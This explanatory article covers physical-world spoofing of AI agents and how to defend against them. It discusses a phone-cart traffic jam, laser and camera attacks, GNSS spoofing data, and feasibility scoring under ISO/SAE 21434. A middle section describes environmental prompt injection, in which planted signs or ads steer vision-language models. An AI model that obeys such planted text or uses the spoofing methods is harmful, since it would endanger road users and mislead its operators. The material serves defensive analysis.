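# Cheap physical-world spoofing of deployed AI agents, and which defences hold

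## What spoofing an agent's perception means

Spoofing means giving a system false input that it accepts as genuine. The systems considered here are agents, which take in information about the world and act on it with little or no human review. Examples include robotaxis, drones, dispatch systems and shopping assistants. Agents depend on satellite signals, sensor readings, signs and strangers' reports, and someone who can falsify one of these may be able to change what an agent does without breaking into any computer. Much of the worry concerns low-sophistication attackers, who have little money, everyday or easily bought equipment, no expert skill and no inside knowledge of the target.

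In a well-known example, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps marked the nearly empty streets around him as jammed. The Next Web dates the performance to the summer of 2019, and Weckert published the video in February 2020. According to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*, Maps treats many slow-moving phones in one place as heavy traffic, turns the street from green to orange or red, and may send drivers another way. Weckert needed little money, but in Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020) he describes spending more than a year borrowing and renting phones for the one-day performance.

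A Google spokesperson responded that the company loved creative uses of Maps, "whether via car or cart or camel". Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, the spokesperson said, but the company had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Benson reported in *Google is mulling what to do* that the company would not say whether it planned to change anything.

Many people doubted the video. Twitter users were discussing it as a possible fake within a day, according to Know Your Meme's *Google Maps Traffic Jam*, and 9to5Google warned that Weckert had not clearly explained his method. Google's spokesperson declined to say whether the stunt had happened, according to The Irish Times' *Berlin artist ‘hacks’ Google Maps to cause fake traffic alert*. But Torrey Hoffman, a Google Maps engineer, wrote "I believe this is possible", as quoted in Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones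 around to create traffic jams* (2020). Weckert later told the same site that "it was real", but he kept the exact date secret to protect the Google accounts on the phones, so outsiders cannot compare his video with traffic records from that day.

Google Maps probably did show the false jam. Other people have since re-created it with fewer phones, and Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration that had accidentally produced the same error, when Maps showed a huge jam on streets full of people and empty of cars. There is much less evidence that the false jam affected drivers. Weckert told Vice of a "subjective feeling" that his walks had changed the traffic, and suggested that diverted cars could cause a real jam somewhere else, but nobody seems to have counted the cars.

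### Genuine sources and true readings

Each of the 99 phones in the cart was real, had its own account and SIM card, and reported its true location. Google Maps treats phones on a road as being there with drivers, as Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* explains, so it took the 99 accurate locations for a queue of cars that did not exist.

So a defender has to check separately whether the source is genuine and whether the reading is true. A source is genuine if the input comes from the device, satellite or person it appears to come from. A reading is true if what the agent takes from the input matches the world. In the Maps case, every source was genuine but the reading, "slow cars here", was false. The opposite can also happen, as when somebody uses an invented account to post an accurate report of a closed road.

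The standards body C2PA maintains a format for attaching signed records of origin to images and other media. A valid record shows that the information in it is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a trusted list, but C2PA acknowledges that it does not show the information is true.

An agent can also mistake genuine sources for independent ones. The 99 phones looked like 99 road users, but one man was pulling all of them. Security researchers use the term Sybil identities for accounts or devices that look independent but that one party runs. Simulated phones can also serve as Sybil identities, as studies of the navigation app Waze have shown.

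### Jamming, hacking and honest error

Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines it for satellite navigation as emissions that do not mimic the satellites' signals but interfere with a receiver's ability to acquire and track them. Spoofing signals do mimic them. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reproduces the FAA's advice to pilots, which warns that spoofing can produce a false position or a false time, and that the effects may begin late and persist after the spoofing has ended. A jammed receiver typically has a gap where its position should be. A spoofed receiver may have a position that looks fine and is wrong, though spoofing can also knock out the position altogether, so a gap does not rule it out. (The FAA's definition covers radio signals only. In the broader sense of the word,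 a doctored sign or an invented review is spoofing as well.)

Hacking, in the strict sense, means getting into a computer, account or network without permission. Weckert did not do this, though he and most of the press called his work a hack. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, makes a similar distinction by covering attacks on what sensors measure and leaving out attacks on the networks that connect vehicles. The distinction matters in practice because passwords, encryption and patched software keep intruders out of a machine but do not help when a working camera is pointed at a misleading scene.

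Honest error is harder to separate from spoofing because the data can look exactly the same. The May Day marchers were not trying to fool anyone. Android Police (2020) passed on a reader's report that scenic stops in Iceland often appear congested because drivers slow down or park to enjoy the view, and Benson relays a similar claim about full passenger trains passing beside a road. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, from Australia's aviation regulator CASA, lists solar activity, radars and multi-path error (signals reaching the receiver by more than one route, for instance after bouncing off a building) among the causes of unintentional interference with satellite receivers, and describes this interference as generally localised and intermittent.

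Spoofing differs from all these in intent, which no sensor measures. This partly helps defenders, because the same defence can work against both accidents and attacks. A service that could tell a crowd on foot from a queue of cars would have got both the demonstration and the handcart right. But attackers choose their time and place, so a system's error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how it will perform against someone trying to fool it.

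### The inputs and how they reach a decision

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) divides a self-driving car's processing into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning works out where the car is and what it should do next, and control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can lead the car to steer, accelerate or brake wrongly.

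Satellite positioning uses global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the precise time t₁ from an atomic clock. The receiver records the arrival time t₂ and, as the US government's poster *How GPS Works* explains, multiplies the travel time by the speed of light c to get its distance from the satellite: d = c(t₂ − t₁). GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, so the signal takes around 0.07 seconds to arrive. A timing error of one microsecond shifts the calculated distance by about 300 metres. Each distance places the receiver on a sphere around one satellite, and the receiver's position is where the spheres meet. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own inexpensive clock.

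The whole calculation depends on the times and locations in the signals. *GPS Interference*, an FAA briefing by Christina Clausnitzer, describes GPS signals as weak and unauthenticated, and most devices as accepting them blindly. Interference has since become a persistent hazard for aircraft. A self-driving car combines its satellite position with data from an inertial measurement unit, which tracks acceleration and orientation, and often with a detailed map. Khan and colleagues note that drones often have simpler systems that rely heavily on GPS and inertial sensors. A ride-hailing dispatcher may have only the position that a driver's phone sends.

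Range sensors measure how far away things are. A LiDAR sensor does this by sending out a laser pulse, timing its reflection, and multiplying half the round-trip time by the speed of light (d = ct/2). A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something about 30 metres away. Measurements in many directions form what NOAA's *What is LIDAR?* calls a "point cloud", in which each point gives the three coordinates of a spot where a pulse bounced back. Software then draws boxes around clusters of points that resemble cars or people, and the planner steers or brakes to avoid them. A LiDAR sensor has to accept light from outside to work, and laser attacks exploit this. Radar uses radio waves. It measures speed as well as distance and copes better with rain and fog, but it gives a coarser picture.

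Cameras do not measure distance directly. A neural network, trained on many labelled pictures, finds objects in the image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. The planner can only work with that output, so if the network mislabels a stop sign, the car may have no other record that the sign is there.

Some newer agents use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text or actions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in robots, such a model often suggests waypoints, objects to pick up or a sequence of steps, which a separate controller then carries out. Because these models can read, they have a problem that older cameras did not. Someone can place text or images in a scene so that an agent reads them as an instruction, which is called environmental prompt injection. Agents cannot simply ignore all text, because they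 need to obey some signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows both kinds of failure in edited photographs of real streets. An unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, and when told to drive forward, it did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. For this reason, *CHAI* (2025) argues that filtering text will not be enough, and that an agent has to judge whether an instruction fits its surroundings and its task.

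Reports from the public include phone traces, reviews and business listings. Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) recounts that Google has used location data from phones to estimate traffic since 2009. The service combines many traces because a single one means little, which is also why Weckert's jam was fragile. 9to5Google reports that the street went back to normal when a car using Maps drove past the cart. Reviews and listings affect decisions more directly. A shopping assistant may read them as text and rank products or shops accordingly, and a navigation service may direct a customer using the address or opening hours in a listing.

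Volunteers' edits have caused trouble for years. Google suspended its public Map Maker tool in 2015 after pranksters added fake landmarks. CNN recalls that one was a park in Pakistan in the shape of an Android robot urinating on an Apple logo. Map Maker had reviewers, but contributors with a good enough record could eventually skip them. Such errors also spread to other services. Malwarebytes describes an offensive edit at the map supplier Mapbox that turned up in Snapchat and the Weather Channel.

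With all four kinds of input, an attack can fool one part of an agent without changing what the agent does. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm." A car brakes for a phantom object in a LiDAR scan only if the object survives comparison with the camera data and then affects the planner's decision. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the false input had the intended effect, therefore means little unless one knows whether the researchers measured it at the sensor, the model or the whole vehicle. Weckert's video is evidence that the map turned red, but it doesn't show how many drivers changed route.

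### Three families of defence

Provenance checks test where a reading came from. Examples include a signature on a satellite signal and proof that a reviewer bought the product.

Cross-validation compares one input with others that measure the same thing by different means, such as a satellite position with the distance that the wheels have rolled. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for an unrelated way of testing models.)

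Anomaly detection raises an alarm when input is abnormal or physically implausible. A typical example is a clock that suddenly jumps. The FAA tells pilots to watch for time shifts as one sign of interference, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*.

An agent that detects a doubtful input still has to respond, possibly while moving at speed or hovering over a crowd. It might slow down, stop, or ask a person. Engineers call this response the fallback.

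## Rating each input by what it costs to fake

Someone protecting an agent first needs a list of everything it takes in from outside. For a self-driving car, the obvious entries are the sensors. *Survey of Navigational Perception Sensors’ Security in Autonomous Vehicles* (Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues, 2025) includes ultrasonic sensors as well as the kinds described above. The surroundings belong on the list too. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment itself becomes the attack surface when somebody rearranges or marks the objects around a robot, and such an attack may keep working after a software update.

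Each entry also needs to state who can change the value that reaches the agent, which decision depends on that value, and how bad a false value would be.

| Input | Who can write to it | Decision that rests on it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Anyone transmitting within range | Route, and sometimes lane | Wrong street, or a drone off course |
| LiDAR returns | Anyone who can shine a suitable laser at the sensor | Braking and steering | Sudden stop or collision |
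| Signs and text in view | Anyone who can put something up by the road | Speed, turns, stops | Driving into a closed road |
| Phone traces | Anyone with phones and accounts | Route | Delay |
| Product reviews | Anyone with an account | What to buy | Wasted money or an unsafe product |

The second column mostly contains strangers, whereas in ordinary computer security it would mostly contain people with passwords. The last column depends on who is using the input, so one input may need several rows. For example, a false traffic jam that delays a commuter by ten minutes could be much more serious for an ambulance.

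### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers seeking approval for a new type of vehicle to carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must consider every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk", and the authorities must refuse approval if it does not.

Several of the listed threats are forms of spoofing, including false messages to the vehicle (such as GNSS messages), Sybil attacks that simulate many vehicles on the road, information from an untrusted source, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the data a sensor collects, for instance with a magnet. Doctored road signs and planted text are not listed separately, so a maker would have to treat them as another relevant risk.

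The countermeasures in the annex fit some of these threats poorly. The vehicle must guard against false GNSS messages by verifying that messages are authentic and intact. The measures prescribed against physical manipulation are meant to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which would not stop someone who fools a sensor from outside the vehicle. The annex more usefully suggests that makers could correlate data from different sources, but this suggestion appears beside the entries on falsified driving data such as mileage. A maker must still find another suitable measure if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

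In its *UN R155* (2023) proposal, the engineering body SAE asked a UN working party to reconsider the GNSS example because carmakers had not yet widely deployed cryptographic authentication of satellite signals. The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed but warned that the example could become a requirement in practice, as it already had for one supplier. The January 2025 text still contains the example. The UK's April proposal, *UN R155* (2026), would amend the annex again, including entries on spoofing and Sybil attacks.

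This duty under Regulation 155 applies only to makers of road vehicles. Makers of drones, map services and shopping assistants could still use the same method.

### How the rating works

The usual companion to the regulation is ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. ISO (2021) lists the first edition as the published one, and Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on a second to start in 2026 and take at least three years. Analysts rate how badly an attack would harm road users, from negligible to severe, and how feasible it is, from very low to high, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. They rate feasibility instead of probability because attackers look for the easiest way in and, as the software company itemis explains in its glossary (*Attack Feasibility*), don't choose at random.

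The standard has three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one adapts ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating the security of IT products, which also exists as Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). An analyst gives the attack points for five factors and adds them up. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the points in the vehicle standard:

| Factor | Levels and points |
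|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

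A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. (A low score is therefore bad news for the defender.)

Published copies of the table give different points for time. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) has the same points for the other four factors and the same bands, but only 4 points for six months and 10 for three years. The version above is probably right, because *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) also gives 19 points for anything over six months, and the Common Criteria table matches Breier and Hou's at every step they share.

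Common Criteria defines a layman as someone with no particular expertise and a proficient person as someone familiar with how that type of product behaves. It classes equipment as standard if it is readily available, specialised if it takes some effort to get, and bespoke if it may need to be specially made. An easy window means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product.

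The two simpler methods suit spoofing badly. One uses only the attacker's route to the target, and automatically rates anything that needs physical access as very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Here V is the attack route, C is complexity, P is the privileges an attacker needs and U is whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. That always counts as very low, since the very low band extends to 1.05. Breier and Hou conclude that both methods give a trivial physical attack the same rating as an extremely difficult one. Their paper covers attacks on vehicle electronics, but an analyst who classified a doctored road sign as a physical attack would have the same problem.

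### A phone cart and a roadside laser

In 2025, university researchers demonstrated a roadside laser system that tracked a moving car and aimed at its LiDAR sensor. The points below compare this system with Weckert's cart and are estimates based on general published descriptions.

| Factor | Phone cart | Roadside laser, first builder |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1: up to a week to collect phones | 17: one to six months of development |
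| Expertise | 0: layman | 6: expert |
| Knowledge of the target | 0: public | 0: public |
| Window of opportunity | 1: less than a day on a street | 1: less than a day beside a road |
| Equipment | 4: ordinary phones, but many of them | 7: specially built |
| **Total** | **6: high feasibility** | **31: very low feasibility** |

Nearly all of the 25-point gap comes from time and expertise. Both attackers work in public places, and neither needs secrets from the maker. (Breier and Hou recommend treating knowledge as public if an attacker could recover it from a unit bought on the open market.)

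Several of these scores are judgement calls, and the cart's elapsed time is the hardest to score. Weckert spent more than a year gathering phones. Taken literally, that is worth 19 points, which would bring the cart's total to 24 and make it a low-feasibility attack. This seems wrong, since someone with more money could have rented the phones in a week, and other people have re-created the jam with fewer. Where one resource can replace another, Common Criteria has evaluators use the lower-scoring combination. The equipment score is debatable too. One phone is clearly standard equipment, but Common Criteria classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised, and 99 phones fall in between. Scoring them as standard would lower the total to 2 without changing the feasibility rating.

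The laser's class is less certain. If its builders needed experts in several distinct fields, the total rises to 33 and the class stays the same. But with the elapsed-time points that Röttgermann and colleagues print, the total falls to 18, which is medium. They also examine an older scheme, HEAVENS, which omits elapsed time and scores the other four factors from 0 to 3. With their conversion, the cart would still be high and the laser medium. The laser is harder than the cart in all these versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the laser's class.

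Röttgermann and colleagues expect different analysts to choose different scores, and note that a points system cannot remove that uncertainty. Common Criteria describes its own values as "not mathematically proven".

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the five-factor method to vehicle cameras. However, according to a standards proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the ISO/IEC 18045 table has no specific information about attacks on deep-learning products, and evaluators cannot use it for them without changes or extra guidance.

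The rating of a harm depends on the easiest attack that can cause it, so even a good score for one attack does not settle the rating. Breier and Hou say that one attack "dominates" another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so a laser that only makes the car stop adds little to the risk. A laser that hides a real obstacle causes a different kind of harm and needs its own rating.

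### Who counts as a low-sophistication attacker

The five factors also make it possible to define the low-sophistication attacker precisely, as someone who stays within all of these limits:

- no more than a month of preparation (0–4 points)
- layman or proficient, but not expert (0–3)
- public information only (0)
- unlimited or easy access (0–1)
- standard equipment, or specialised equipment that is easy to buy (0–4)
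- costs that one person could pay from ordinary savings (no points, because the table has no column for money)

The points add up to at most 12, so any attack within this person's reach has high feasibility. But attacks by people who don't meet the definition of unsophisticated used here can also be highly feasible. Breier and Hou score one attack at 11 although it takes an expert, because the expert can follow a published procedure. A layman with a confidential tip from an employee might score only 7. The definition therefore limits each factor separately instead of using the total.

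Someone who re-created Weckert's jam with a few borrowed phones would fit the definition, but the builders of the laser would not, because of their expertise and equipment. The limits are a choice, and a defender worried about patient amateurs could reasonably allow more than a month.

A defender can also use the rating to set a goal. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) describes "targeted attack feasibility", the rating that a customer and supplier want an attack to have once the defences are in place. The specification for it was still a draft in July 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026). For a cheap attack on an important input, a sensible target would be a feasibility rating at least one class below high.

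### What the score leaves out

The rating gives no points for motive. Common Criteria treats motive as part of an attacker's potential, but warns that except at the extremes it is hard to turn motivation into a probability of attack. It is also hard to judge what an asset is worth to someone else. Leaving motive out can make two equally easy attacks look equally urgent. Weckert was making an artwork, whereas fake reviews have a market price and can earn money for the seller who buys them, so a defender should expect many more fake reviews than attacks like Weckert's.

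The score is also a poor guide to how often an attack will work. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can get the same score as one that always succeeds, unless the analyst counts the failed attempts in the elapsed time. The basic Common Criteria model leaves out an attack's reliance on unlikely chance events, though evaluators may cite that reliance to justify a different rating.

Repeating an attack may take much less effort than inventing it. Smart-card certifiers rate the two separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. In one of Breier and Hou's examples, an electronic attack on a vehicle's start-up or update check, the first attacker scores 27 and a follower using the published method scores 11. The attack's feasibility rating therefore rises from very low to high, although the vehicle is unchanged. Breier and Hou recommend rating for the follower unless there is evidence that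 each new attack needs the same preparation.

The rating accounts for the chance of being caught only indirectly. An unlimited window of opportunity implies no risk of detection during access, but the rating gives no points for a likely arrest, a blocked account or an alarm that goes off in time. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) found that attacks can receive identical risk values even when detectors catch some of them far more often than others. A person operating a laser beside a road also takes a personal risk that someone posting reviews from another country does not.

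Ready-made attack tools can change a score most abruptly. An attacker normally needs skill to use advanced equipment, but Common Criteria notes an exception when others create and distribute tools that take little expertise. In the laser example, the attack would score 18, or medium, for a follower who spent a month building a copy. If a company sold a finished device that a proficient buyer could learn to use in a week, and it counted as specialised equipment, the score would be 9, or high. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so a rating from the design stage may be badly out of date while the cars are still in use.

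## Satellite position

Much of the world's transport still relies on the oldest civil GPS signal, L1 C/A. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says that many ships use only this signal. He adds that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can interpret any other signal.

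### Why the old signals are easy to imitate

Satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Six northern European states that measured interference around the Baltic put genuine signals at −160 to −130 dBm, according to *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The upper figure is a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so a transmitter on the ground can easily produce a stronger signal.

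The L1 C/A format is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver for it. The signal has no signature, so a receiver can check that a message has the right format but not who sent it. According to a Royal Institute of Navigation report cited in Hunt's *GPS jamming is emerging as an increasingly prevalent — and troubling — weapon*, only military signals had security features until recently.

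Humphreys built the first publicly acknowledged civil GPS spoofer in 2008, and military officials at first dismissed the threat as manageable. According to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, he dates the first spoofing outside the laboratory to 2016, when Russia began using it around places connected with President Putin's travels.

### What a spoofed receiver shows

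A spoofed receiver usually keeps giving a position, and nothing on the screen marks it as false. In the Gulf in 2026, ships' screens showed supertankers on dry land, cargo vessels in airports and many ships sailing in circles. An experienced crew quickly recognises errors like these, but smaller ones are harder to spot. A commercial pilot told Hunt of map shifts of up to a mile, and CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the association of air traffic control providers, warns that an aircraft may drift or turn off course so subtly that the pilots do not notice at first.

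A pilots' working group quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* found that the false information can include the altitude, time and date. A wrong time disrupts equipment unrelated to steering. CANSO describes air traffic computers ending their text link with an aircraft because a false signal had reset the aircraft's clock, which no longer matched theirs. Spoofing can also set off false terrain warnings in the cockpit.

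At sea, each vessel broadcasts its position through the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes that position from the ship's own satellite receiver. A spoofed ship therefore sends false positions to everyone nearby, even if its crew has stopped trusting the screen. Humphreys thinks a single ship could probably get through the Strait of Hormuz without satellite positioning, but 130 to 150 vessels use the strait on an average day and their captains need to know where the others are. An automated system that plans around AIS traffic has the same problem, because genuine ships are reporting the wrong positions.

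The effects can also last long after an aircraft leaves the area. Using data on about 370,000 flights, IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) found that receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. In an example from ICAO, an Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam in November 2024 met false signals near Smolensk and Rostov before entering European airspace.

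### The scale in 2025 and 2026

The most widely repeated aviation figure is that interference affected about 123,000 flights in early 2025. It comes from the six states' evidence in the ICAO paper, which counts flights affected by interference from Russian territory: 23,438 in January, 28,010 in February, 29,877 in March and 41,282 in April, for a total of 122,607. The share of flights affected in the airspace concerned rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025.

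This total covers both jamming and spoofing. The paper gives a separate spoofing count for only one transmitter, near Rostov, which spoofed 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025. It mentions other spoofers in Kaliningrad, Saint Petersburg and Soltsy but gives no flight counts for them, so the spoofed share of the 123,000 is unknown. The states that supplied the numbers were also accusing Russia, but a board of the International Telecommunication Union had already concluded that the source was on Russian territory. In October 2025 the ICAO Assembly condemned both Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation.

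IATA, the airlines' trade association, publishes several measures that are easy to confuse. IATA (2026) compares reported incidents in 2025 with those in 2023. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quotes larger percentages from IATA's director general, which compare 2024 with 2023.

| What IATA measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reported interference, all kinds | 2023 to 2024 | up 175% |
| Reported GPS spoofing | 2023 to 2024 | up 500% |
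| Reported jamming | 2023 to 2025 | up 67% |
| Reported GPS spoofing | 2023 to 2025 | up 193% |
| GPS losses recorded by aircraft | 2021 to 2024 | up 220% |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 2021 to 2025 | 28.1 to 57.1 |

The two spoofing figures are hard to reconcile. A 500% rise from 2023 to 2024 means six times as many reports, and a 193% rise from 2023 to 2025 means about 2.9 times as many, so reports would have roughly halved between 2024 and 2025. IATA's 2026 release mentions no fall. A change in the data or in which airlines report seems more likely, and neither percentage reliably shows a trend.

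The last row is more reliable because the data come from aircraft and don't depend on whether a crew files a report. The rate was 56.1 in 2024 and provisionally 57.1 in 2025, so it had almost stopped rising. *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (The Hitavada, December 2025) gave IATA's estimate as 59. The 220% in the row above, which Hunt reports, is probably larger than the change in the rate because the programme was recording more flights. Both rows count lost signals, and IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026.

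A manager at the avionics maker Honeywell told Aviation Week that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, received reports of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He said the true number is believed to be 50 times higher, which would be 300,000. He gave no basis for the multiplier, and Honeywell sells equipment against spoofing. EASA's more recent article, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026), reports a significant increase in recent years but gives no number.

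The largest event for shipping came with Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Interference affected more than 1,100 ships in and around the Gulf within 24 hours, according to *Widespread GPS Jamming Hits 1,000-plus Ships in the Middle East* by the shipping intelligence firm Windward. Hunt dates this to 28 February 2026. Windward found 21 new clusters of affected ships on the first day and 38 a day later. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 affected vessels up to 3 March, and each disruption typically lasted three to four hours. The two firms probably define an affected ship differently. An advisory of 7 March from the maritime information centre JMIC (2026) confirms that interference and shifted positions were continuing.

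Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* reports about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Gulf region. Windward uses "jamming" for both lost signals and false positions, so its totals don't measure spoofing alone. The same page dates the 1,100 ships to the first two weeks of the war, but then gives 1,650 for the same two weeks. The first-day report and Hunt's account both date the 1,100 ships to the first 24 hours, so that period is more likely to be correct.

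The damage from this interference is harder to estimate. Analysts think it contributed to a collision between the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, but Front Eagle's operator called the collision a "navigational" incident. Qatar stopped maritime navigation for two days that October because of a GPS disruption. Interference was only one of the reasons traffic through Hormuz nearly stopped in March 2026, since ships were also under attack and insurers were withdrawing cover.

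### Who does it, and at what cost

Most spoofing of satellite position is military, and it isn't cheap. IATA calls military forces the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and CANSO attributes spoofing to states "with few exceptions". They do it mainly to deflect drones and missiles. Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran was spoofing ships in the Strait of Hormuz, probably from a tall tower or a tethered balloon. The Radionavigation Laboratory adds that Gulf states may have been interfering with signals along their own shores to divert Iranian drones.

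Interference seems to affect civil traffic mostly by accident. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a working paper from July 2025, found no sign that interference in or near conflict zones was deliberately aimed at civil aircraft. Humphreys disagrees about part of the Russian activity, arguing in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) that some of the techniques seem designed to disrupt Western aviation and that interference far from the front is more likely to be offensive. Polish researchers also found a shift from spoofing to jamming near Kaliningrad, according to heise online's *Study*.

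Spoofing is rare enough in the United States that a single case makes the news. Inside GNSS's *LA/Long Beach VTIS Records Spoofing Event in January 2026 GPS Test Window* (2026) describes one at the service that monitors ship traffic for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. It coincided with a GPS test, and the RNT Foundation, which republished the article, concluded that not all spoofing is malicious.

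Running many powerful transmitters for months takes a state, but a single device may cost far less. Humphreys suspects that the circles on ships' screens are the default pattern of certain low-cost spoofers on the open market, and Honeywell's Ben Mohr told Aviation Week that non-state actors have access to "pretty inexpensive systems". In the five-factor rating, such a device would score about 9, the same as a ready-made laser, which is high feasibility. (The score is an estimate, and it assumes a target within the device's range.)

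Evidence of civilian spoofing is mostly anecdotal. Ships have used false positions to evade sanctions or fish in protected areas, and pirates have used them to misdirect cargo vessels, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation report that Hunt cites. Cheap personal jammers are easy to buy online, although many states ban their use. They only block signals and do not create false positions. The statistics above come almost entirely from aircraft and large ships, so a weak device that affected one street or one delivery drone would probably not appear in them.

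### The data-centre cargo thefts

Thefts in 2026 show how much money a false position could be worth to ordinary criminals. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC News report that thieves had taken more than $100 million of AI data-centre equipment in transit since June. NBC identified about two dozen such thefts across the United States since the previous year. The freight-security firm Overhaul has separately tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting, according to *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026). Thieves are also choosing their loads more carefully. TechSpot reports figures from the tracking service CargoNet showing that cargo thefts of all kinds fell 26% in a year while the value stolen more than doubled.

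A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after another driver rammed the escort vehicle and an "unknown actor" manipulated a GPS tracker. Other thefts were larger, including one in Reno that cost $38 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*.

Nobody has said publicly how the tracker was manipulated. Tom's Hardware lists "GPS signal spoofing" among the gangs' methods, but Wilkins's wording could also describe jamming, tampering with the device, or sending false coordinates to the tracking service through a hijacked account. Tom's Hardware also lists hacking and phishing but doesn't say how many of the thefts depended on them. In the two cases that Wilkins describes in detail, the thieves relied most obviously on a car. They also rammed the escort of a trailer bound for Georgia, and $13 million of equipment disappeared from the trailer.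 Wilkins mentions no false position in that case.

The uncertainty matters for anyone protecting a dispatch system. The tracker calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it over a mobile network to an account on a server, and the dispatcher sees only what the account shows. A better receiver protects against false satellite signals, but not against a thief who has the account password. A dispatch agent that treats the map as proof of where the load is would be wrong whether the signals were faked or the account was compromised.

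### Signed navigation messages

Galileo now offers civil users a way to check its messages. The feature, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became available in 2025 after several years of public testing. Signing every message in full would take too long, since OSNMA has only about 20 bits per second to work with and one ordinary digital signature of 512 bits would occupy it for nearly 26 seconds. Galileo instead uses short tags and releases the keys for them late:

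1. The operators create a chain of secret keys in which each key is the hash of the next, Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ). A hash is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse, so somebody who knows one key can work out the earlier ones but not the later ones.
2. They publish the start of the chain, K₀, with a full digital signature. The receiver checks this once, using a public key that it has stored.
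3. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data m with a short tag, T = MAC(Kᵢ, m), where MAC stands for message authentication code. At this point Kᵢ is still secret.
4. Normally about 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts Kᵢ. The receiver hashes it back to a key that it already trusts, recalculates the tag and compares the two.

A forger would need Kᵢ at step 3 to produce a valid tag, but only the operators have it then. After step 4 everybody has it, so the receiver must reject any tag that arrives too late. To tell whether a tag is late, the receiver needs the approximate time from another source.

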